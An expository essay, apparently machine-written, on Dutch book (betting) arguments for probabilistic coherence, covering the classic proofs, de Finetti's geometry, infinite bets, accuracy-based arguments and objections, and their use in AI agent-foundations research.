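# Betting Arguments and the Beliefs of Artificial Agents

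## What a betting argument is and why AI researchers use it

A betting argument, better known as a Dutch book argument, is an attempt to show that certain degrees of belief are defective because someone could use them to take money from whoever holds them. Philosophers and mathematicians devised the first of these arguments in the 1920s and 1930s to explain why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. AI researchers have since adopted them in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners and decision-makers. These researchers use them to study what an artificial agent should believe about the world, mathematics, its own later opinions and its own actions.

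Suppose a company runs a program that forecasts events and trades on its forecasts. The program puts the chance of rain in London tomorrow at 51%. A different part of its code handles negative questions, and it puts the chance of no rain at 51% too. A rain ticket pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, a no-rain ticket pays $1 if it stays dry, and the program will buy or sell either one for 51 cents. A stranger sells it one of each. The program has now paid $1.02, and exactly one of its tickets will pay out, so it loses 2 cents whatever the weather. If it holds its prices steady, it will lose $200 on ten thousand pairs. If both prices had been 49 cents, the stranger would have bought the pair for 98 cents and collected the dollar. The figure of 51 cents comes from *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology.

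A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The program's credence in rain is 0.51. A *betting price* is the amount at which an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Philosophers often use a "betting quotient" q and a stake S instead. The buyer pays qS, makes a net gain of S − qS if the proposition is true, and loses qS if it is false. With a stake of $1, the quotient equals the price. The *bookmaker* is the real or imagined opponent who chooses which bets to offer at the agent's prices, here the stranger. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at those prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. An agent open to such a loss is *exploitable*. Credences are *coherent* if some probability distribution could produce them. For finitely many propositions, credences are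 coherent exactly when using them as betting prices allows no Dutch book.

An agent can be coherent and still be wrong. A program that prices rain at 1 cent and no rain at 99 cents is coherent, but in a wet week it will lose heavily to anyone who has looked out of the window. De Finetti, one of the two inventors of the argument, used to have his students post prices on Italian football matches. Gillies reports in *The subjective theory* that the porter joined in and nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anyone else. Losing to the porter shows a lack of knowledge about football, but a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an incoherent agent without knowing the sport, using only the agent's prices and some addition.

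### The four steps

Every betting argument has four parts: a link from an agent's beliefs to acceptable bets, a bookmaker with stated powers, a demonstration that the agent loses, and a conclusion about what the agent ought to believe.

In the trading program, a line of code links credence to price by making the trading half post the forecasting half's credence as a price. For a person, or a language model that only states percentages, we have to assume the link. The weaker assumption is that an agent with credence q in a proposition finds the $1 ticket acceptable at q dollars, whether as buyer or seller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on the subject, some authors assume that the agent will actually take such bets. This ties the belief more closely to the loss, but it isn't true of people in general, since they can always decline.

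Gillies describes a procedure that makes the link between price and belief more plausible. Ms A, a psychologist, wants to measure how strongly Mr B believes something. He names his price for a bet on it, and she decides the size of the bet and which of them is the buyer only after he has done so. He would quote a low price if he knew he was buying and a high one if he knew he was selling. Since he doesn't know which, he does best to quote what he thinks the bet is worth. The sums have to be small relative to his wealth, so that the bet cannot hurt him, but large enough for him to think about it.

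Frank Ramsey, the other inventor of the betting argument, thought betting was less special than it looks, since "all our lives we are in a sense betting". A traveller who sets out for the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. De Finetti did not take the betting scheme literally either. As *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) interprets his papers, he used the scheme to define credence for an idealized agent and conceded that nobody would really accept all the bets it calls for.

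The argument also needs assumptions about what the bookmaker knows and may do. The stranger knows both prices, picks his side of each bet, and has no information about the weather. A bookmaker who already knew tomorrow's weather could profit from any agent less than certain of it, but the loss would show only that he was better informed. The same problem is harder to spot in mathematics. Someone who has computed a distant digit of pi can take money from anyone who has not, though it would be odd to call them irrational for being unsure. The natural remedy is to count only losses that the bookmaker can arrange by examining the agent's credences, without knowing more about the facts than the agent does. It is difficult to decide how much logic and computation he may use in that examination, and much of the recent work in AI is about this question.

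To show that an agent is sure to lose, one lists every possible outcome, adds up the agent's gains and losses in each, and checks that the total is always negative. If it rains, the program gains 49 cents on one ticket and loses 51 on the other, for a net loss of 2 cents. If it stays dry, the tickets swap results and the net loss is the same. Neither purchase looks bad alone, because the program values a rain ticket at 0.51 × $1, which is exactly its price. A complete argument must also show that an agent that obeys the proposed constraint is safe from a bookmaker with the same powers. Otherwise, every agent might face such a loss, and the loss would give nobody a reason to adopt the constraint.

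The possibility of losing money does not by itself show that an agent ought to have different credences. The program may never meet the stranger, or its owner may forbid it to trade with him. A bookmaker who mistakenly bought both tickets from the program at 51 cents each, instead of selling them, would give it a guaranteed profit. One response, which goes back to Ramsey, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. He wrote that if a person's credences broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the form in which someone offered the options, and he thought this absurd. The program is inconsistent in this way because it values the two tickets at $1.02 when it prices them separately, although owning both is the same as owning a dollar. The most disputed question in the philosophical literature is whether this shows that the credences themselves are at fault.

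Betting arguments differ mostly in what the bookmaker is allowed to do. If he can make only finitely many bets, all at one time, the argument supports the ordinary laws of probability. If he can bet again after the agent has learned something, and knows beforehand how the agent will revise its credences, the argument supports a rule for revising them. If he can make infinitely many bets at once, it supports countable additivity, the principle that when a proposition could be true in an infinite list of separate ways, its probability is the sum of theirs. This last set of bets is purely theoretical, since nobody could place and settle infinitely many bets, and de Finetti himself rejected the principle. Giving the bookmaker more power yields stronger constraints on the agent, but it also makes it less clear why the agent should care about losing to him.

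### From Ramsey to self-improving machines

Ramsey, a Cambridge logician, and de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, reached the argument independently. Ramsey wrote his essay "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and read a large part of it to a philosophy club in Cambridge. It was published in 1931, a year after he died at 26. De Finetti had worked out a full account by April 1928 and began to publish it in 1930. His best-known statement comes from lectures he gave in Paris in 1935 and published in 1937. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*, the mathematician Émile Borel had already put forward the underlying idea, that probability is degree of belief, in a 1924 review of John Maynard Keynes.

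Ramsey, too, was arguing against Keynes, who held that probability is a logical relation between propositions and that people can at least sometimes perceive it. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive it, and suspected that others could not either, since they agreed so little about particular cases. But if a probability is only the strength of a person's belief, two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ, and it is no longer obvious why their numbers should obey any mathematical laws. Ramsey mentioned the explanation, the guaranteed loss, in passing. He remarked that a person whose credences broke the laws "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor", and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to prove by it. De Finetti made the guaranteed loss the foundation of a theory, but gave it up late in life. In a 1981 paper he wrote that betting belongs to the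 theory of games, and recommended scoring rules, which grade a forecaster's stated probabilities against what happens.

The idea reached AI safety partly through economics. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a related foundation for the theory that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probability. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied that theory to machines that rewrite their own code. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he argued that self-improvement tends to remove "irrationalities and vulnerabilities" whatever the machine's initial design. Vulnerabilities here are places where the system is open to loss or even destruction. The accompanying paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), concludes that such systems converge on an architecture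 that comes from von Neumann's work. Omohundro replaces Ramsey's cunning bettor with anything that could profit from a system's mistakes, and uses the argument to predict how machines will reason rather than to show how one should.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asked instead what optimal reasoning looks like for "resource-bounded agents in the physical world" (*Aligning advanced AI with human interests*), that is, for agents that cannot compute everything. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the institute's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where they compared the situation to chess before computers. Claude Shannon's idealized chess player, which searches the whole tree of possible moves, was never practical to build, but it gave programmers an ideal for their shortcuts to approximate.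 Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for reasoning in general. They argued that where lives are at stake, extensive testing combined with a feeling that the system will go on working is not enough, and one needs to understand why it should.

Ordinary probability theory could not fill the role, because it assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box of ramps and levers in which a ball enters through one chute and leaves through one of two others. A reasoner may have the full plans and still be unable to tell where the ball will come out, because working it out would take too long. This is called *logical uncertainty*, and nearly all practical reasoning involves some of it. Earlier writers had mostly listed properties that good reasoning under logical uncertainty should have. A betting standard was attractive because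 researchers could weaken it in a controlled way, by weakening the bookmaker, and then see which of those properties followed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) did this in *Logical Induction* by counting only bookmakers whose strategies an efficient algorithm can generate, and many of the desired properties followed from that one condition.

### Three conclusions from one loss

Ramsey, Omohundro and the MIRI researchers argued for different conclusions, which later discussions often conflate. One is that rationality requires coherence, another is that designers should build coherent agents, and a third is the prediction that advanced AI systems will turn out to be coherent whatever anyone intends. A Dutch book is at most a starting point for each conclusion, and each requires quite different additional premises.

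The claim about rationality is supposed to hold for any agent, including one that never bets. Deriving it from a guaranteed loss requires the norm that an agent's credences ought to determine which bets it considers fair, and that if those bets together guarantee a loss, the fault lies in the agent's beliefs rather than in how it spends money or whom it bets with. No observation of people or machines could establish or refute this. Most humans are surely incoherent somewhere, and a defender of the claim will grant that.

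The recommendation to designers rests on practical benefits and drawbacks, so it could be sound even if the claim about rationality were false. The owner of the trading program has reason to avoid losing $200 whichever theory of rationality is correct. But the recommendation does need some reason to expect that incoherence will do harm where the system operates, and that removing it will not take too much computation. Two prices can be made coherent with a single subtraction. For thousands of logically connected questions, even checking whether the answers are coherent is in general an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of questions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their own algorithm is of theoretical interest and not practical. A designer might therefore accept coherence as the ideal and still use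 the available computing power to make the forecasts more accurate. For safety, Soares and Fallenstein want reasoning that people can understand and trust, but they also want agents that accept correction, and a proof that a system cannot be exploited does not show that it will accept correction.

The prediction depends on the process that produces the system. Self-improvement, training or market competition has to find the vulnerabilities, and removing them has to be a better option than tolerating them or avoiding the bets in question. Omohundro expected self-improvement to find and remove them. Casper (2020) argues for doubt with the Achilles Heel hypothesis, which holds that even a potentially superintelligent system may have stable "decision-theoretic delusions" that lead it to make obviously irrational choices when an adversary sets up the situation. Casper bases this on a survey of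 known dilemmas and paradoxes in decision theory, so it shows how such a weakness could arise more than how common one would be. Still, Casper identifies a gap in the prediction. A weakness that appears only under rare and contrived conditions does a system almost no harm until someone contrives them, so there is little pressure to remove it before then. For example, the trading program will keep quoting 51 cents for rain and 51 cents for no rain as long as nobody sells it both bets.

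## How a guaranteed loss yields the laws of probability

The trading program with its two 51-cent prices is one case of a general theorem. If an agent's betting prices break any law of probability, a bookmaker who knows only the prices can put together bets that lose the agent money in every possible outcome. The laws in question come down to three axioms:

- *Non-negativity*: no proposition has a credence below 0.
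- *Normalization*: a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1.
- *Finite additivity*: if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

### A book against each violation

Suppose an agent sets a price of minus 5 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if some proposition is true. It is then willing to sell the ticket at that price, which means paying someone 5 cents to take it. The agent loses 5 cents if the proposition is false and $1.05 if it is true.

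Now suppose the agent prices a ticket on "it will rain or it won't" at 90 cents. The bookmaker buys the ticket, and the agent has to pay out a dollar whatever the weather, so it loses 10 cents. If the price is $1.10, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket instead and makes 10 cents.

A book against a violation of additivity takes three bets. Say that before a football match the agent prices a home win at 40 cents, a draw at 30 cents, and "home win or draw" at 60 cents. The first two prices add up to 70 cents, so the combined ticket is 10 cents too cheap. Following the recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bookmaker sells the agent the two separate tickets and buys the combined one from it. The agent's gains and losses are then:

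| Result | Home-win ticket, bought at $0.40 | Draw ticket, bought at $0.30 | Combined ticket, sold at $0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +$0.60 | −$0.30 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Draw | −$0.40 | +$0.70 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Away win | −$0.40 | −$0.30 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |

The agent pays 70 cents and takes in 60, and it loses the 10-cent difference whatever the result of the match. If the home side wins or draws, the agent collects a dollar on one ticket and pays the bookmaker a dollar on the combined one. If the home side loses, no ticket pays out. If the agent had priced the combined ticket at 80 cents, the bookmaker would have reversed all three bets and again made 10 cents.

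Other familiar rules follow from the axioms. The credences in rain and no rain must sum to 1 because exactly one of them must happen. The trading program breaks this rule. If every thunderstorm brings rain, the credence in a thunderstorm cannot exceed the credence in rain, because the credence in rain equals the credence in a thunderstorm plus the credence in rain without one, which cannot be below 0.

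### Credences as points

These recipes deal with one broken axiom at a time, and sometimes no axiom applies directly. An agent might price only three tickets on the match, "home win or draw", "draw or away win" and "home win or away win", at 60 cents each. No two of these propositions exclude each other, so additivity does not connect the prices. But exactly two of the tickets will pay out whatever the result, so the bookmaker buys all three for $1.80 and collects $2.

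De Finetti found a geometrical picture that covers every case. In the rain example, the agent's credences in rain and no rain are the coordinates of a point, so the trading program is at (0.51, 0.51). Outcomes are also points, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The only possible outcomes are (1, 0), a wet day, and (0, 1), a dry day. The coherent pairs of credences form the straight line between these two points, and the program's point lies slightly off that line.

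Credences in n propositions form a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible world, meaning each way the propositions could turn out together, is also a point, with every coordinate either 0 or 1. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a short proof of de Finetti's result that credences are coherent exactly when their point is a weighted average of the possible worlds, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A probability distribution gives each world a weight, and a proposition's probability is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Averaging the worlds' points with these weights gives the same total in each coordinate, because a world contributes its weight where its coordinate is 1 and nothing where it is 0. Conversely, any such set of weights is a probability distribution over the worlds.

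For the first three football tickets, the possible worlds are (1, 0, 1) for a home win, (0, 1, 1) for a draw and (0, 0, 0) for an away win. If the first two worlds have weights a and b, the weighted average is (a, b, a + b). The third coordinate is always the sum of the other two, as additivity requires. These averages form a triangle, and the agent's point, (0.40, 0.30, 0.60), lies outside it.

The bookmaker can read his bets off the same picture. Let c be the agent's point and c\* the nearest coherent point. A line drawn between them at right angles to the direction from c\* to c (a plane in three dimensions) separates c from every possible world. The bookmaker offers the agent a stake on each proposition equal to the corresponding coordinate of c − c\*, where a positive number means that the agent buys and a negative one that it sells. In world w, the agent's net gain is

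(c − c\*) · (w − c) = Σ (cᵢ − cᵢ\*)(wᵢ − cᵢ),

that is, each stake times the difference between what a $1 ticket pays and what it costs, added up over all the tickets. Because c\* is the nearest coherent point, the directions from c\* to c and from c\* to any world form at least a right angle. It follows that the agent loses at least the squared distance between c and c\* in every world. In the football case, c\* is about (0.367, 0.267, 0.633), so the stakes are about (0.033, 0.033, −0.033). The agent buys the first two tickets and sells the third in equal amounts, which is the book in the table at a thirtieth of the size.

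*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents this proof and uses the same geometry for several other principles. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by solving a linear program to find the book with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. The theorem also applies in finance, where it determines which prices allow a riskless profit. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) identifies it with the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, with prices in place of beliefs.

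### The converse theorem

The argument must also show that an agent that obeys the laws of probability is safe from a guaranteed loss. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the omission of this step a "gaping loophole" in the usual presentation.

Conversely, if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Kemeny (1955), in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, and Lehman (1955), in *On confirmation and rational betting*, proved this converse theorem independently. The geometry gives a quick proof. If the agent's point is a weighted average of the possible worlds, we can average its net gain over those worlds using the same weights. Each ticket's average payoff equals its price, so the average gain is zero whatever the stakes. If the agent lost money in every world, the average would have to be negative.

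This protects the agent from a certain loss but not from every foolish bet. An agent with credence 0 in something possible will give away tickets on it for nothing, so the agent may lose and cannot win. The logician Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard of fairness that excludes such bets. Kemeny showed that meeting this standard requires one further axiom, which he called "highly controversial". In effect, the axiom allows the agent to give credence 0 only to what is impossible. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states the converse too strongly, as if the ordinary axioms already ruled such bets out.

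Both theorems also depend on which worlds are on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if b has F, then something has F". This is a logical truth but not a tautology of propositional logic, so an agent could satisfy the narrowest version of the second axiom, price the sentence at 90 cents, and lose 10 cents for certain. Extending the axiom to all logical truths covers this sentence but not others, such as "nothing is both red and green all over". Each extension also requires the agent to know more. No mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth, so an agent that has to compute its opinions cannot in general list every possible world.

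### Infinitely many bets

Kemeny and Lehman allowed the bookmaker only finitely many bets, and the converse theorem needs this limit. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which God is about to pick one of infinitely many planets. The Archangel Gabriel believes the choice is completely fair, so he has to give every planet the same credence. Any positive real number would add up to more than 1 over enough planets, so the credence must be zero, or infinitesimal if we allow such numbers. This violates none of the three axioms, since finite additivity covers only finite sums.

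Satan numbers the planets and offers Gabriel a bet on each one. Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n, and receives $1/2ⁿ otherwise. Every bet looks favorable, so Gabriel takes them all. But he must lose $2 on one of them, and he wins less than $1 in total on the others. Gabriel loses $1.50 overall if God picks planet 1, and $1.125 if God picks planet 3.

Countable additivity would protect Gabriel from this book by requiring his credences in the separate planets to add up to 1. It would also prevent him from giving every planet the same credence, since infinitely many equal numbers sum to either zero or infinity. De Finetti rejected the principle because he thought a reasonable person could regard an infinite lottery as fair.

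Even countable additivity does not protect an agent from every infinite book. In another of their cases, Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays $3 if tails comes up on toss 1 and costs $1 if it never comes up. The second costs $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and pays $9 if it first comes up on toss 2. The third costs $10 for toss 2 and pays $21 for toss 3, and the sequence continues in the same way. The expected gains on these three bets are $1.50, 25 cents and 12.5 cents, and all the later ones are positive too. But the gain on each bet is a dollar less than the loss on the next, so anyone who takes them all loses exactly $1 whatever happens. The credences here are the ordinary probabilities for a fair coin, so with infinitely many bets and no cap on the stakes, the converse theorem fails even for an agent that obeys every law of probability and values every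 dollar equally.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments "have no force whatsoever in infinite cases". They say the mistake is to assume that an agent who judges each bet favorable must also judge the whole package favorable. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number of them, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever she does about the others. Yet taking them all is worse than taking none. The example contains no probabilities, so the problem cannot come from Eve's credences. An agent can likewise judge each of infinitely many bets favorable and refuse the package without contradicting itself.

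They admit that their position has a drawback. Gabriel could sort the planets into groups of five, with one odd-numbered planet in each, and ask God which group contains the chosen planet. Whatever God answers, Gabriel's credence that the planet has an odd number will become 1/5. If he used groups of three, again with one odd-numbered planet in each, it would become 1/3. Gabriel can therefore decide in advance what his credence will be by choosing the size of the groups.

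### The argument from accuracy

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, wanted an argument for the same laws that did not involve bets, because losing money is a practical misfortune, and we can learn little from it about how well someone's beliefs represent the world. He started from a game of de Finetti's in which a player assigns numbers to some propositions and later receives a penalty that depends on how far those numbers were from the truth, where 1 means true and 0 means false. De Finetti used squared error, which forecasters know as the Brier score.

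Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. The true proposition adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the penalty and the false one adds 0.6² = 0.36, so the total is 0.52 whether or not A is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. A lower penalty means greater accuracy, so the second pair is more accurate whether or not A is true, which means the first pair is dominated.

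Squared error is squared distance in the geometrical picture, so this argument also uses the nearest coherent point. Moving there from an incoherent point brings the agent closer to every possible world and reduces its score by at least the squared length of the move, which in this example is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the bookmaker sets his stakes by the same move, he sells the agent two tickets for 6 cents each, each paying 10 cents if it wins, and makes exactly 2 cents.

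De Finetti could choose any penalty, because a player who cares about money will try to reduce it. Joyce had a harder task, since a person who cares about the truth has reason to minimize a score only if it measures inaccuracy. He therefore set conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proved that under every such measure, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that dominates it. He avoided assuming that a rational person minimizes expected inaccuracy, because an expectation makes sense only for someone whose credences already obey the laws of probability.

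The result depends on the measure of inaccuracy. If we use plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.00, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of credences in A and not-A dominates any other, because each pair's two possible scores add up to 2. The usual objection to plain distance is that it gives forecasters a reason to misreport their credences. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster with credence 0.6 in an event, who expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.47 for announcing 0.65. Under squared error, the expected penalties are 0.24 and 0.2425, so honesty is better. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters always expect the lowest penalty when they announce their actual credences.

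Predd and colleagues proved that, under any continuous proper scoring rule that adds up the penalties for separate propositions, each incoherent forecast is beaten in every possible world by some coherent one, and no forecast dominates a coherent one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches the same conclusion under conditions much weaker than additivity. Proper rules are now the standard assumption in this literature, but they bring back some of the circularity that Joyce wanted to avoid. A proper rule is defined using an expected penalty that gives A the weight p and not-A the weight 1 − p, which assumes that the two credences sum to 1.

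This argument also runs into problems when an agent has infinitely many credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, showed that for a large class of proper scoring rules, the accuracy standard agrees with the betting standard if only finitely many forecasts are scored at a time. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) replies that this result may support a different argument for the laws of probability, but that it does not by itself extend the original one, which concerns the accuracy of all the agent's credences together.

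### Coherent and badly wrong

An incoherent agent can become coherent and end up less accurate. An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A is certain to become more accurate if it changes both to 0.5. But if it moves to 0.9 in A and 0.1 in not-A, and A is false, its total squared error rises from 0.52 to 1.62.

The program that priced rain at 1 cent was coherent and still lost heavily in a wet week, and the accuracy argument does not rule out such forecasts either. Suppose a forecaster is certain that it will snow in the Sahara every day next July. The forecaster's point is one of the possible worlds, and no other forecast dominates it, because it would score a perfect zero if the snow fell. If the snow doesn't fall, the score is 2, the worst possible on two propositions. An incoherent agent with 0.51 on each side would have scored 0.5002. Hájek makes a similar point about money,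 that a sure loss of a penny is much better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

The theorems don't determine a starting distribution either. As Predd and colleagues note, neither of two different coherent forecasts dominates the other. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.01 in a proposition and one that starts with 0.99 can both pass every test described so far.

If we also rule out losses that are expected only on average, an agent that knows something about objective chances has fewer credences to choose from. Suppose it knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, but its credence in heads is 0.9. It will pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, which is worth at most 70 cents on average. The agent may win on any given toss, so this is not a Dutch book, but it will almost certainly lose money over many tosses. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book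 Arguments* replaces the possible worlds in the geometrical proof with the possible chances, and shows that an agent avoids such losses if its credence is a weighted average of those chances. For this coin, any credence from 0.3 to 0.7 will do.

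## Does the possibility of a loss show that a belief is defective?

Philosophers accept the theorem that an agent with incoherent prices is open to a Dutch book, but they disagree about whether this shows anything wrong with the agent's credences, since the agent may never meet a bookmaker and might even profit from its prices.

### Refusing to bet

Hájek compares the threat of a loss to the risk of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice run that risk, but this alone is no reason to stay away, since it matters how likely such a death is. Similarly, an agent that thinks cunning bookmakers are rare has little reason to correct its credences to guard against them, and it can refuse to bet if one does appear.

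The best reply is Ramsey's remark that we are betting all our lives. His traveller can refuse a bookmaker's bets but must still decide whether to set out for the station, so credences guide choices whether or not anyone offers a bet. But the remark does not show that a traveller with incoherent credences is sure to lose, because the railway does not set its timetable to profit from the inconsistencies.

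Sometimes the loss occurs without a bookmaker. Suppose the company stops its program from trading and uses it only to forecast, and two departments are preparing a garden party. One orders a marquee if rain is more likely than not, and the other orders sun umbrellas if a dry day is more likely than not. If the program gives a 51% chance to rain and a 51% chance to a dry day, both departments place their orders, and the company is bound to waste one of them. The loss occurs even though the program can no longer bet, because other people still act on its forecasts. But it also takes some bad luck, since both credences have to fall just above a threshold that somebody is using. For most decisions, an error of one percentage point would make no difference.

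A designer who lets the program trade automatically puts it in what philosophers call a forced betting situation, where the agent must post prices and an opponent chooses the size and direction of the bets. Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1976 that incoherence is irrational in such a situation, then tried to extend this conclusion to agents in general. Kennedy and Chihara (1979) objected that even in a forced betting situation, the best prices to post may differ from the most reasonable credences. Suppose an agent must price a bet that pays $1 if a mathematical sentence is true. The agent knows the sentence is either provable or refutable but has no idea which. The opponent has worked out the answer and can set the stakes high enough to ruin the agent. A price of 50 cents guarantees ruin, while a price of $1 or of nothing gives the agent an even chance of escape. The agent does better posting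 one of the extreme prices, although its evidence supports a credence of one half.

### Guaranteed gains

Hájek uses the term *Czech book* for a set of bets that guarantees the agent a gain. If the stranger bought both of the trading program's tickets by mistake, he would give it a Czech book worth 2 cents. An incoherent agent's prices always allow a Czech book, because reversing every bet in a Dutch book produces one, while a coherent agent's prices never do. By the reasoning of the original argument, it seems that everyone ought to be incoherent to have a chance of the guaranteed gain.

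Hájek repairs the argument by considering favorable bets as well as fair ones. The usual argument covers only bets at exactly the agent's prices, but an agent that will sell a ticket for 50 cents will also sell it for 51. Take a coherent program with a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. If a customer offers it 51 cents for each ticket, it accepts both offers and makes the same 2 cents as the incoherent program. If the stranger offers to sell it the two tickets at that price, it refuses. Coherent agents can therefore have guaranteed gains too, and the converse theorem still rules out guaranteed losses, since favorable bets can only raise their average gain.

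The repair does not cover a benefactor who will trade only at the agent's posted prices and always picks the side that favors the agent. The incoherent program gains 2 cents a pair from him, while the coherent one gains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that an agent surrounded by such people, and interested only in money, could do well to be incoherent. A designer can usually tell whether this situation is likely. In a market where the other traders want to make as much as they can, a Czech book arises only when someone makes a mistake. If the designer did expect a benefactor, the trading half of the program could post incoherent prices for him without any change to the program's forecasts.

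### Bets taken together

A Dutch book usually contains several bets, and it works only if the agent accepts them all. The argument therefore depends on the *package principle*, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values, so bets that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together. Schick rejected this principle in 1986, arguing that the value of a bet can depend on which other bets the agent holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to win the price of a newspaper, but he won't take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

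One could state the payoffs in units of utility instead of dollars, where utility measures how much the man wants each outcome. The usual way of defining utility is to prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility with coherent credences. Hájek notes that this proof would already be an argument for the laws of probability, so the Dutch book would be unnecessary. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, avoids the difficulty by considering only "simple agents", who value nothing except money and value every dollar equally. No person has ever had those values, but a designer could easily give them to a trading program.

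Even a simple agent can avoid a guaranteed loss without changing its credences if it looks at its whole portfolio. Christensen discusses an agent with a credence of 1/3 in P and 1/3 in not-P. It will sell a $1 ticket on either for about 33 cents, so a bookmaker can buy both for about 67 cents and collect a dollar. Suppose that before each trade the agent must also work out the combined result of all its bets in every possible outcome, and refuse the trade if it would lose money in all of them. It sells the ticket on P for 33 cents, but it refuses to sell the other at the same price because it would then have taken in about 67 cents and would owe a dollar whatever happened.

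The agent's incoherence causes two other problems. First, its choices depend on the order of the offers, which is close to what Ramsey called absurd. Having sold the ticket on P for 33 cents, it will not sell the ticket on not-P for less than 67. If the bookmaker had asked for not-P first, it would have sold that ticket for 33 cents and demanded 67 for P. Second, it loses money on average. Suppose the bookmaker tosses a fair coin and buys only one ticket, on P if the coin lands heads and on not-P if it lands tails. Exactly one of the two tickets will pay, so he has an even chance of holding the winning one whether or not P is true. His ticket cost him 33 cents and is worth 50 on average. If he does this on ten thousand unrelated questions, the agent can expect to lose about $1,667. The portfolio rule will never stop a trade, because it is always possible that every ticket he bought will lose.

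When many questions are logically connected, applying the rule also involves the same computational difficulty as checking the credences for coherence. Designers can therefore use a portfolio check as a precaution against one kind of loss, but it is a poor substitute for consistent forecasts.

A different way out is to challenge the prices themselves. Pruss (2019) distinguishes two ways of valuing a wager made up of several bets. One can value each bet and add up the results, or one can work out the total payoff in each case and weight it by the credence that this case will occur. The two methods agree for coherent credences but can disagree for incoherent ones, and the usual theorem uses the first. To see how much depends on this, apply the second method to a single ticket. If the agent sells a ticket on P for s dollars, it gains s if P is false and loses 1 − s if P is true. It has a credence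 of 1/3 in each case, so the expected gain is

s/3 − (1 − s)/3,

which is zero when s is 50 cents. The same holds for the ticket on not-P. At those prices there is no Dutch book at all.

The usual calculation gives 33 cents because it weights the case where P is false by 1 − 1/3, or 2/3, rather than by the agent's credence in not-P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hedden (2013) drew attention to this assumption, that the credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1. He called it Negation Coherence and observed that it follows from the laws of probability, so the argument assumes part of what it is supposed to prove. This gap affects only part of the argument. Suppose the football agent whose combined ticket was 10 cents too cheap has credences in each proposition and its negation that do sum to 1. Both methods then give the same price for each ticket, and the agent still loses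 the 10 cents if it considers the tickets one at a time.

### Valuing one thing twice

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops Ramsey's idea that the loss is only a symptom. On this reading, the bookmaker sells the agent an item at a high price, buys the same item back at a low one, and keeps the difference. The loss is a dramatic sign that the agent gives "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing", a flaw that Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency. The flaw may be small, and Armendt allows that rewards for inconsistency may outweigh it. But it exists before anyone offers a bet, so neither refusing to bet nor meeting a generous bookmaker removes it.

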